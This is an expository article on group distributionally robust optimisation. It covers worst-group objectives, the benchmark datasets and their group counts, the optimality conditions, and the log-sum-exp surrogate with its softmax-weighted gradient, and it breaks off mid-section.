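# Group distributionally robust optimisation: the worst-group objective, its smooth surrogates and their gradients

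## Average loss, group loss and the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to minimise its loss on the worst group in a fixed list of groups of examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, and a model can reach a low average while failing almost completely on a small group. Group DRO is part of the wider field of distributionally robust optimisation, which studies decisions that perform well under the worst of a set of possible probability distributions.

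### Training on the average

Here, a model is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a label y, such as the kind of bird in it. Its parameters θ are its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how bad the prediction is on one example. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.05 if that probability is 95%, and about 3.0 if it is 5%.

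The gradient ∇ℓ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples because using the whole dataset for every step would take too long.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary choice of what to descend on. With n training examples it looks for

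min over θ of (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i).

The average loss weights every example equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size. A classifier can therefore do well on average while failing on small groups. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 95%, but wrong on all 56 waterbirds over land and all 184 landbirds over water.

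Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. It predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it, and it can fail to hold in other data. Real networks rely partly on the background rule. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave 93.6% accuracy on average and 74.9% on the worst group.

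### Group loss and worst-group loss

A group is a subset of the examples that someone defines before training. The usual recipe makes one group for each combination of a label y and an attribute a, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. If group g has n_g training examples, its group loss is

L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i),

and the ERM objective is the weighted sum Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ). Waterbirds over land have a weight of 56/4,795, about 1.2%. If their group loss rises by 1.0, a fall of only 0.016 in the loss on landbirds over land makes up for it in the average.

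The worst-group loss is max_g L_g(θ), and group DRO chooses θ to minimise it. Group sizes drop out of this objective: 56 photographs matter as much as 3,498 once their loss is the largest. (An equivalent form, a minimum over θ of a maximum over group weights, is the one that most algorithms use.)

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest share of correct answers in any group, usually measured on test data. Researchers report it because it is what a user would notice, but they train on the loss because accuracy changes in jumps and its gradient is zero between them. The group with the lowest accuracy may not have the highest loss, since a few very confident mistakes can give one group a higher loss than another with more mistakes that are all narrow.

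Collecting more data in the same proportions does not necessarily reduce the worst-group loss. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) prove this in *Agnostic Federated Learning* with an example of two sources whose examples all have the same input. In the first source the label is always 1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the sources are equally represented, three-quarters of the labels are 1, so the predictor with the lowest average loss gives label 1 probability 3/4. Its cross-entropy loss is log(4/3), about 0.29, on the first source and log(4/√3), about 0.84, on the second. A predictor that gives each label probability 1/2 has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on both sources, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. The difference of about 0.14 between the two predictors' worst-case losses remains however many examples one collects in these proportions.

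However, the loss on the first source more than doubles in order to reduce the loss on a source whose labels are coin flips. Whether group DRO should make this trade depends partly on whether a group's high loss comes from neglect in training or from noise in its labels.

### The three datasets and their groups

Much of the experimental work uses Waterbirds and two other datasets that Sagawa and colleagues divided into groups in the same way. The counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

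| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
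| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 886 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatrosses to mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the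 groups by their shares of the training data. They warn that the balanced validation set makes tuning a method easier than it would be in practice, where validation data are usually as skewed as the training data. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of the bird labels are wrong, and the team behind *MaskTune* (2022), a method against spurious correlations, has released a corrected version.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. At an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so small differences between methods on this group are weak evidence that one is better.

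MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowdworkers produced the data, and negation ended up correlated with contradiction. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. Only about 7% of all pairs contain such a word, so the shortcut helps on far fewer examples than the background does in Waterbirds.

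### Who supplies the group labels

Group DRO needs training data in triplets (x, y, g), where g is the group of each example. Someone has to suspect the misleading attribute beforehand and record it for every example. This took little effort for the three datasets above, because the researchers had added the backgrounds themselves, CelebA came with annotated traits, and a word search finds the negations.

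Group labels are seldom so easy to get. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital. No one would have labelled those markers before noticing the problem. Even when the attribute is known, labelling it may cost too much or raise privacy concerns. Some methods therefore train without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021), for example, trains a first model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Such methods still tend to use group labels on a validation set to choose between models, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the labels matter more for this choice than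 for training.

Once the model is in use, it receives only x. Under the usual recipe, g could not be an input anyway, because it contains the label y that the model has to predict. The group labels therefore affect only the training objective and the later scoring, where researchers need them to compute worst-group accuracy on test data.

### Some mathematical terms

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, which is why proofs about gradient descent often assume convexity. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so the worst-group loss is convex whenever the group losses are, though it can have kinks where two groups tie for the highest loss. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in θ.

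The simplex Δ_m is the set of all lists of m non-negative numbers that sum to one. For three groups it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on a single group. A point q in the simplex describes a test set in which a fraction q_g of the examples comes from each group g.

The entropy H(q) = −Σ_g q_g log q_g measures how evenly q spreads its weight. It is zero when one group has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log m, when all m groups have equal weight. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains entropy as the expected information content of an event, where an event of probability p has information content −log p, so rarer events carry more information.

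The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far q lies from another distribution p: KL(q, p) = Σ_g q_g log(q_g/p_g). It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. If p is the training shares of the four Waterbirds groups, an equal mix of the groups has a divergence of about 1.0 from p, and a test set of only waterbirds over land has one of about 4.5.

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, including atypical examples. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, as are the average and the maximum, so the same model nearly minimises both the ERM and group DRO objectives. Any poor performance on the smallest group appears only on new examples.

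### Where the objective came from

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the general idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work likewise mostly used sets containing every distribution with certain averages. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so the worst case was often one that the data plainly ruled out. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed a set that stays near the data, the "divergence ball", which contains all distributions within a given divergence of the observed one.

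*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) identifies a flaw in using the ball for classifiers. An adversary can reweight individual examples within the ball. If each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0, the adversary shifts weight onto the mistakes, whichever they are, so the worst-case error depends only on how many there are. As long as the adversary cannot push the error to 100%, worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, so minimising it has no advantage over minimising ordinary error.

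To fix this, Hu and colleagues let the adversary change the proportions of groups but not the examples within a group. The user chooses the groups, which can be class labels if the classes may become more or less common (label shift), sub-categories, or the times and places at which the data were collected. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, this method with the classes as groups cut the error under the worst proportions from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. They still confined the proportions to a ball around those of the training set, and the radius in their experiments, 0.5, was too small to include even an equal mix of the Waterbirds groups.

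In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text, with topics as groups. A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Perplexity rose to 43 when reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%. Training for the worst individual sentences would have meant focusing on ungrammatical ones, so they trained for the worst mixture of topics in which no topic exceeds a fixed multiple of its training share. This lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points. An algorithm sorted the sentences into topics, so nobody had to label them by hand.

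Sagawa and colleagues removed the limit on the mixture. Their adversary may pick any q in the simplex, so the worst mixture is the worst group alone. They also applied the method to classifiers large enough to fit their training data perfectly, where the objective alone is not enough for the reason given above.

Mohri and colleagues arrived at the same objective in the same year from federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train a shared model while the data stay on each device. The standard approach weights each device by the amount of data it supplies. Mohri and colleagues objected that this amount can depend on chance factors, such as which phones were charging or online. They proposed training for every mixture of the devices' distributions, with weights anywhere in the simplex or in a chosen part of it. With the whole simplex, this is group DRO with devices as the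 groups. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still uses this setting, with a mixture of clients whose weights are unknown.

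## The min-max objective and its exact solution

Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

In the equivalent form, weights on the groups replace the choice of a single group:

min over θ of max over q in Δ_m of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

### Why the two forms are equal

For a fixed θ, let M be the largest of the m group losses L_g. The weights q_g are non-negative and sum to one, so Σ_g q_g L_g ≤ Σ_g q_g M = M. Putting all the weight on a worst group gives exactly M, so the maximum over q is the worst-group loss. Since this is true for every θ, the two objectives are the same function of θ and have the same minimisers.

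The weighted loss is linear in q, so it always has a maximum at a corner of the simplex. If several groups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of them also reaches M. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes the step as relaxing the choice of a group into a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The relaxation lets an algorithm shift the weights gradually instead of jumping from one group to another.

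If q is the group shares of a future test set, the weighted loss is the expected loss on that test set. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, in which the groups are patients who had different combinations of tests. The training shares reflect how often doctors ordered each combination, which may change as clinical practice does. A model with a worst-group loss of 0.36 has an expected loss of at most 0.36 under any new shares, provided the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

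The proof also requires the expected loss to be linear in the mixture. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that a loss defined as a ratio of two expectations is not linear in this way. Without linearity, the worst mixture may not be a single group. For example, suppose the loss is the variance of a model's errors. If the errors are all +1 in one group and all −1 in another, the loss is 0 in each group but 1 in an equal mixture.

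### An example with two groups

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the group losses are

L_1(θ) = θ² and L_2(θ) = (θ − 1)² + 0.2,

with 90% of the data in group 1 and 10% in group 2. Group 1 would prefer θ = 0 and group 2 would prefer θ = 1, where its loss is still 0.2, perhaps because its labels are noisy.

ERM minimises 0.9 L_1 + 0.1 L_2. The derivative is 2θ − 0.2, so the solution is θ = 0.1. The loss is 0.01 on group 1 and 1.01 on group 2, and the average is 0.11.

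Since L_2 − L_1 = 1.2 − 2θ, group 2 is the worst group when θ is below 0.6, and group 1 is the worst when θ is above it. As θ rises from 0, the worst-group loss falls along L_2 until θ = 0.6, then rises along L_1. The min-max solution is therefore θ = 0.6, where both losses are 0.36.

The average loss is then also 0.36, more than three times what ERM achieves. Group 2's loss has fallen by 0.65 and group 1's has risen by only 0.35, but the average has risen because group 1 has nine times as much data. Which model has the lower expected loss on test data depends on the share s of test examples that come from group 2. The ERM model's expected loss is 0.01 + s, so it beats the robust model when s is below 0.35.

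### The kink at the solution

The worst-group loss has a slope of −0.8 just to the left of θ = 0.6 and 1.2 just to the right, so it has no derivative at 0.6. For a convex function, a subgradient can take the derivative's place. A subgradient at a point is the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never goes above it. At θ = 0.6, every number from −0.8 to 1.2 is a subgradient.

Boyd's lecture slides for a Stanford course on optimisation give the subgradients for the maximum of several differentiable convex functions. At any point, they are the weighted averages, with weights in the simplex, of the gradients of the functions that equal the maximum there. A point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is one of its subgradients. In the example, weights of 0.4 on group 1 and 0.6 on group 2 give 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0, which confirms the solution.

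Taking each gradient step on whichever group is currently the worst, with a step size of 0.1, never settles at this solution. Starting from the ERM solution, θ takes the values 0.10, 0.28, 0.42, 0.54, 0.63, 0.51, 0.60, 0.48, 0.59, 0.67 and so on. The seventh value, 0.604, is almost exactly right, but group 1 is then slightly worse than group 2, and a full step on group 1 raises the worst-group loss from 0.36 to 0.47.

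This happens because the slopes do not shrink near a kink as they do near the bottom of a smooth curve. *Subgradient descent cannot converge for constant step size* (2018), a short teaching note, shows the same behaviour for the function |x|, where a method that starts half a step from zero jumps back and forth across zero forever. Slides for an MIT optimisation course describe the subgradient method as "Not a descent method!" and recommend working with the best point found so far.

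In the two-group example, θ eventually stays between 0.48 and 0.68 with a step size of 0.1, and between 0.588 and 0.608 with a step size of 0.01. The oscillation disappears if the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. An alternative is to replace the objective with a smooth surrogate, which has no kink.

With a step size of 0.01, a step on group 1 changes θ by −0.02θ and a step on group 2 changes it by 0.02(1 − θ). As θ oscillates, these changes can cancel over a long run only if the share of steps on group 2 equals the average value of θ, which is about 0.6. The method therefore steps on groups 1 and 2 in proportions of roughly 0.4 and 0.6, even though it never uses those weights explicitly.

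### The general optimality condition

With many groups and many parameters, the condition is the same. At a minimum of the worst-group loss, some convex combination of the active groups' gradients is zero:

Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ) = 0, with q_g = 0 for every group whose loss is below the maximum.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the set of all convex combinations of the gradients does not contain zero, and let u be the point in it closest to zero. Every gradient then has a positive inner product with u, so a small step in the direction −u lowers all the losses at once, and therefore their maximum, which is impossible at a minimum. They use the gradients of all the groups, but those of the active groups are enough, because a group with a loss strictly below the maximum stays below it after a small enough step.

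The proof requires the losses to be differentiable at the minimum but does not require them to be convex, so it also covers local minima of a neural network's worst-group loss. If the losses are convex, the condition is sufficient as well. For any other parameters θ′,

max_g L_g(θ′) ≥ Σ_g q_g L_g(θ′) ≥ Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) = max_g L_g(θ).

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The second holds because a convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero. The equality holds because only active groups have any weight.

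The condition does not require the losses to be equal across groups. If the constant in L_2 were 1.5 instead of 0.2, the min-max solution would be θ = 1, where the losses are 1.0 and 1.5 and group 2 has all the weight. Moving θ from 0.9 to 1 lowers group 2's loss by only 0.01 but raises group 1's by 0.19. Słowik and Bottou warn about this outcome when one group's data are of poor quality, for instance because of bad cameras. Using excess losses, which subtract each group's lowest attainable loss, would give θ = 0.5.

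### Fixed weights in the convex case

Since the weights 0.4 and 0.6 lead to the robust solution, one possible approach is to fix the weights in advance and train as usual. In the two-group example, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = q_2, where q_2 is the weight of group 2. The table gives the results for several values of q_2.

| Weight on group 2 | Best θ for that weight | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Weighted loss | Worst-group loss |
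|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

In every row, the weighted loss is a lower bound on the min-max value and the worst-group loss is an upper bound. The bounds meet at a weight of 0.6. Equal weights, which balance the groups, come close but leave group 2 with a loss of 0.45. A weight of 0.8 is too high and makes group 1 the worst group.

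*Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses θ to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses q to raise it. Whoever chooses second knows the other's choice, so max over q of min over θ is never larger than min over θ of max over q. By the minimax theorem, the two are equal if the weighted loss is continuous, convex in θ and linear in q, and θ and q each range over a closed, bounded convex set.

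The players then have a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither can improve on alone. In the example, it is θ = 0.6 with weights 0.4 and 0.6. At θ = 0.6, every choice of q gives a weighted loss of 0.36. With these weights fixed, the weighted loss is (θ − 0.6)² + 0.36, which is lowest at θ = 0.6.

Sagawa and colleagues use the theorem to prove their Proposition 1: under these conditions, some fixed weighting has the robust solution among its minimisers. Let θ* solve the min-max problem and q* the max-min problem, and write L(θ, q) for the weighted loss. The proof then has three steps:

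1. By the minimax theorem, max over q of L(θ*, q) equals min over θ of L(θ, q*).
2. The value L(θ*, q*) lies between these two quantities, because it is at most the maximum and at least the minimum.
3. All three are therefore equal, so θ* minimises L(θ, q*).

The robust solution is among the minimisers of the weighted loss, but the other minimisers may not be robust. If L_1 = θ and L_2 = 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, the supporting weights are equal and the weighted loss is 1/2 for every θ. Every θ therefore minimises it, including θ = 0, where group 2 has a loss of 1, but only θ = 1/2 is robust. When the weighted loss has a single minimiser, as in the first example, that minimiser is the robust solution.

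Finding the right weights is a larger difficulty. If we replace the constant 0.2 in L_2 with c, where c is between 0 and 1, the supporting weight on group 2 is (1 + c)/2. This weight depends on how low group 2's loss can go, not on the 90% and 10% data shares, so we cannot find it by counting examples. Sagawa and colleagues note that in general the weights depend on the robust solution itself, and that finding them means solving the max-min problem, which is no easier than group DRO. Common choices such as inverse group size are heuristics.

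Słowik and Bottou also prove a kind of converse. Any local minimum of a fixed weighting of the group losses is also a local minimum of the min-max problem obtained by subtracting from each group's loss its value at that minimum. In the example, subtracting 0.01 from L_1 and 1.01 from L_2 makes the ERM solution the robust one. Choosing weights or these constants is thus a way of deciding which differences between groups are acceptable. Słowik and Bottou suggest that the constants may be easier to choose, because the best loss attainable on each group gives a reference point.

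### Where fixed weights fail

The equivalence can fail when the losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common data points and a parameter between 0 and 1. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. For any weights, the weighted loss is lowest at one of two other parameter values, where the worst-case loss is 1.0.

Słowik and Bottou give a similar example in formulas:

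C_1(w) = tanh(1 + w) + εw² and C_2(w) = tanh(1 − w) + εw²,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and ε is a small positive number. The larger of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. Only equal weights make the gradient zero at that point, as the optimality condition requires. But both curves bend downwards there, so w = 0 is a local maximum of their average. With ε = 0.001, the average is lowest near w = 3.8 and w = −3.8, where one loss is about 1.01 and the other about −0.98. No fixed weighting leads to the robust solution. Słowik and Bottou show that a common type of group DRO algorithm, which alternates between minimising a weighted loss and adjusting the weights, fails at such points too.

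It is uncertain how often this happens in real networks. Słowik and Bottou argue that it should be rare in very large networks, because the loss along the training path tends to be nearly flat in most directions, curving strongly upward in a few and only weakly downward in others. They call this a safe bet but do not prove it.

Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, reach a more precise result by optimising over all bounded prediction functions instead of over a network's parameters. They do this because the cross-entropy loss is convex in the probabilities that the network outputs, but generally not in its parameters. They prove that a minimax theorem holds in this setting for bounded losses. The robust predictor is then the best predictor for the mixture of groups whose lowest achievable loss is highest. In the earlier example from Mohri and colleagues, this mixture consists only of the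 source with coin-flip labels.

This result suggests that the counterexamples depend on a restricted family of models. It applies directly only if the model can represent any such function and training finds the best one, conditions that hold at most approximately in practice. The weights must also be estimated. Thudi and Maddison's method does this by training a separate model on each group and then solving a concave maximisation problem over the weights.

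Some non-convex models allow direct guarantees. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) study a single artificial neuron with squared loss and arbitrarily corrupted labels. Their algorithm finds parameters whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. This guarantee is much weaker than exact optimality, and the model is far smaller than those used in practice.

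### Single examples against whole groups

The adversary in group DRO chooses far fewer weights than it would with a divergence ball over single examples, but there is no limit on how far it can move them. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs in 4 groups, so the adversary chooses 4 weights instead of 4,795.

The difference is large in practice. A ball wide enough to contain a test set of only the 56 waterbirds over land also contains the uniform distribution on any other 56 photographs, including the 56 with the highest losses, some of which may be mislabelled. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a model with a single real-valued output, a solution of the ball problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. This loss has a gradient that grows faster on badly predicted examples, so it is more sensitive to outliers.

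The adversary in group DRO cannot give mislabelled photographs more weight than others in the same group. Because of this restriction, the guarantee does not cover a subset that nobody defined as a group.

### Restricted weight sets

Allowing every mixture can be too cautious when some mixtures are implausible. Hu and colleagues show that, for their ball around the training shares with Pearson's divergence and a small enough radius δ, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group losses. In the two-group example, a radius of 1 lets group 2's share rise from 10% to at most 40%. The solution is θ = 0.4, with an average loss of 0.20 and a worst-group loss of 0.56. All three values lie between those for ERM and group DRO.

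Soma and colleagues are concerned with outlier groups. Suppose five groups have losses of 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first cannot be reduced because that group's labels are mostly noise. The worst-group loss stays at 2.0 however much the other groups improve, so the objective gives no reason to improve them. Algorithms that form groups automatically may well produce such groups.

One remedy is to cap every weight at 1/k. The adversary's best choice is then to put weight 1/k on each of the k worst groups, so the objective becomes the average of the k largest group losses. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) explain why this holds in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*. The corners of the capped set are the weightings that are uniform on k items and zero elsewhere, and a linear function has its maximum at one of them. With k = 2, the objective for the five groups above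 is 1.3, and it falls if the second-worst group improves. Setting k = 1 gives group DRO, and setting k to the number of groups gives the plain average of the group losses. For a given k, the guarantee covers every test set in which no group's share exceeds 1/k.

Soma and colleagues generalise this to weights by rank. They fix a list of weights α_1 ≥ α_2 ≥ … ≥ α_m that sum to one, and let the adversary assign them to the groups in any order, or average several such assignments. The adversary does best by giving the largest weight to the group with the highest loss, the next largest to the next group, and so on. The objective is therefore

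α_1 × (largest loss) + α_2 × (second-largest loss) + … + α_m × (smallest loss).

With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the objective for the five groups is 1.28. If the weights fall very steeply, the objective approximates lexicographic fairness, which minimises the largest loss first, then the second largest among the solutions that remain, and so on. Plain group DRO does not distinguish between those remaining solutions, so its objective would not change if the second-largest loss rose from 0.6 to 1.9.

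## The log-sum-exp surrogate and its softmax-weighted gradient

The worst-group loss has kinks because the adversary's best weights can jump. In the two-group example, all the weight moves from group 2 to group 1 as θ passes 0.6. If the adversary also earns a small reward for spreading the weight, the best weights change gradually and the objective has a derivative everywhere. With entropy as the reward, the objective becomes the log-sum-exp surrogate

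R_η(θ) = (1/η) log Σ_g exp(η L_g(θ)),

where the sharpness η is a positive number that the user chooses. The idea is old: Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, cite a paper from 1972 that smooths a maximum this way.

### Adding entropy to the inner maximisation

For a fixed θ, the adversary now looks for the weights that maximise

Σ_g q_g L_g + (1/η) H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of the weights and Σ_g q_g = 1.

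A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the constraint. We differentiate

Σ_g q_g L_g − (1/η) Σ_g q_g log q_g − λ(Σ_g q_g − 1)

with respect to q_g and set the result to zero:

L_g − (1/η)(log q_g + 1) − λ = 0, so log q_g = η L_g − (1 + ηλ).

The term in brackets is the same for every group, so q_g is proportional to exp(η L_g). Since the weights sum to one,

q_g = exp(η L_g) / Z, with Z = Σ_h exp(η L_h).

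These are the softmax weights. They are positive without any further constraint, and they are the only solution because entropy is strictly concave.

To find the maximum value, we substitute log q_g = η L_g − log Z into the entropy, which gives H(q) = log Z − η Σ_g q_g L_g. Multiplying this by 1/η and adding the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g cancels the second term and leaves (1/η) log Z, which is R_η.

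*A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models* (2019) cites a 2005 paper by Yurii Nesterov for this result. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result to analyse Prompt-GDRO, a method for training language models to reason.

### Distance from the worst-group loss

Let M be the worst-group loss. The sum Z contains the term exp(ηM), and none of its m terms is larger, so exp(ηM) ≤ Z ≤ m exp(ηM). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

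M ≤ R_η ≤ M + (log m)/η.

With four groups, the surrogate exceeds the worst-group loss by at most 0.14 at η = 10 and at most 0.014 at η = 100. It reaches the upper bound exactly when all the groups have the same loss. If only k groups tie for the highest loss and the others have much lower losses, the excess is about (log k)/η.

The bounds also limit how much we lose by minimising the surrogate. Let θ_η minimise R_η and let θ* minimise the worst-group loss. Then

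max_g L_g(θ_η) ≤ R_η(θ_η) ≤ R_η(θ*) ≤ max_g L_g(θ*) + (log m)/η.

This does not require convex losses, but θ_η has to be a global minimiser, and for a neural network nobody can usually check that.

An overshoot at ties is a serious problem when estimating the maximum itself. In *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how well patients would do if each received the best treatment for them, and two treatments often work equally well. They reject log-sum-exp for this purpose because its bias at ties is generally too large for valid confidence intervals. An overshoot does less harm in training, and one that was the same for every θ would not move the minimiser.

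### Versions with equal weights and with data shares

Two common variants put fixed weights inside the logarithm:

(1/η) log Σ_g (1/m) exp(η L_g) and (1/η) log Σ_g p_g exp(η L_g),

where p_g = n_g/n is group g's share of the training data.

The version with 1/m is R_η minus the constant (log m)/η, so it has the same gradient and the same minimiser. It approaches the worst-group loss from below instead of from above. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, call it "mellowmax" and show that it tends to the plain average of its inputs as η goes to 0. (R_η itself grows without limit, because (log m)/η does. *Optimizing Initial Feature-Mapping Variables from Given Designs via Tracking* (2026), a paper on engineering design, gives the plain average as the limit of the version without 1/m, which is a slip.)

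The version with data shares tends to the ERM objective as η tends to 0. When η is small, exp(η L_g) is about 1 + η L_g, so the sum is about 1 + η Σ_g p_g L_g. Since log(1 + x) is about x for small x, taking the logarithm and dividing by η leaves Σ_g p_g L_g. The next term in the expansion is η/2 times the variance of the group losses, so a small positive η adds a mild penalty on differences between groups to the ERM objective.

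This version also comes from a maximisation over q, with a different reward:

max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g − (1/η) KL(q, p).

Qiu, Lumbreras and colleagues (2026) state this form for arbitrary reference weights p in *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization*. The adversary may still choose any mixture, but it incurs a penalty for moving away from the training shares, and the penalty shrinks as η grows. Putting all the weight on group g incurs a penalty of log(1/p_g)/η, which is 4.45/η for waterbirds over land. With equal reference weights, the penalty is 1.39/η for every group.

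The resulting weights are proportional to p_g exp(η L_g), where p_g is the group's share of the data, so a rare group gets less weight than a common one with the same loss. Waterbirds has 62 times as many landbirds over land as waterbirds over land, and the two groups get equal weight only when the rare group's loss is higher by 4.1/η. At η = 1, this would happen if the model gave the correct label a probability of about 95% on the common group and 1.5% on the rare one. The versions with and without p_g agree as η → ∞, but at moderate η the version with p_g can be much closer to ERM.

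### The gradient by two routes

The chain rule gives the gradient of the surrogate directly. The derivative of log Z is 1/Z times the derivative of Z, and each term of Z contributes η exp(η L_g) ∇L_g. The factor η cancels the 1/η in front:

∇R_η = (1/η) × (1/Z) × Σ_g η exp(η L_g) ∇L_g = Σ_g q_g ∇L_g.

The gradient is thus an average of the group gradients with the softmax weights.

The envelope argument gives the same gradient without differentiating exponentials. Write F(θ, q) for the weighted loss plus (1/η)H(q), so that R_η(θ) is the maximum of F over q. A small change in θ affects F directly, through the group losses, and indirectly, because the best q moves. At the best q, the derivative of F with respect to each weight equals the same multiplier λ, by the Lagrange condition. The changes in the weights sum to zero, so the indirect effect is λ × 0 = 0. The gradient of R_η is therefore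 the direct effect, Σ_g q_g ∇L_g, evaluated at the best q.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the argument with V(θ) = max over a of (θa − a²/2). The maximum is at a = θ, so V(θ) = θ²/2 and its derivative is θ. Differentiating θa − a²/2 with respect to θ while holding a fixed gives a, which equals θ at the maximum.

Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary derivative only if the maximiser is unique. When two groups tie for the highest loss, every mixture of them attains the maximum, so the maximiser is not unique. Adding entropy makes it unique. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) proves the same for a family of penalties on q that includes negative entropy.

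### What the softmax weights depend on

The ratio of two groups' weights depends only on the gap between their losses:

q_g / q_h = exp(η(L_g − L_h)).

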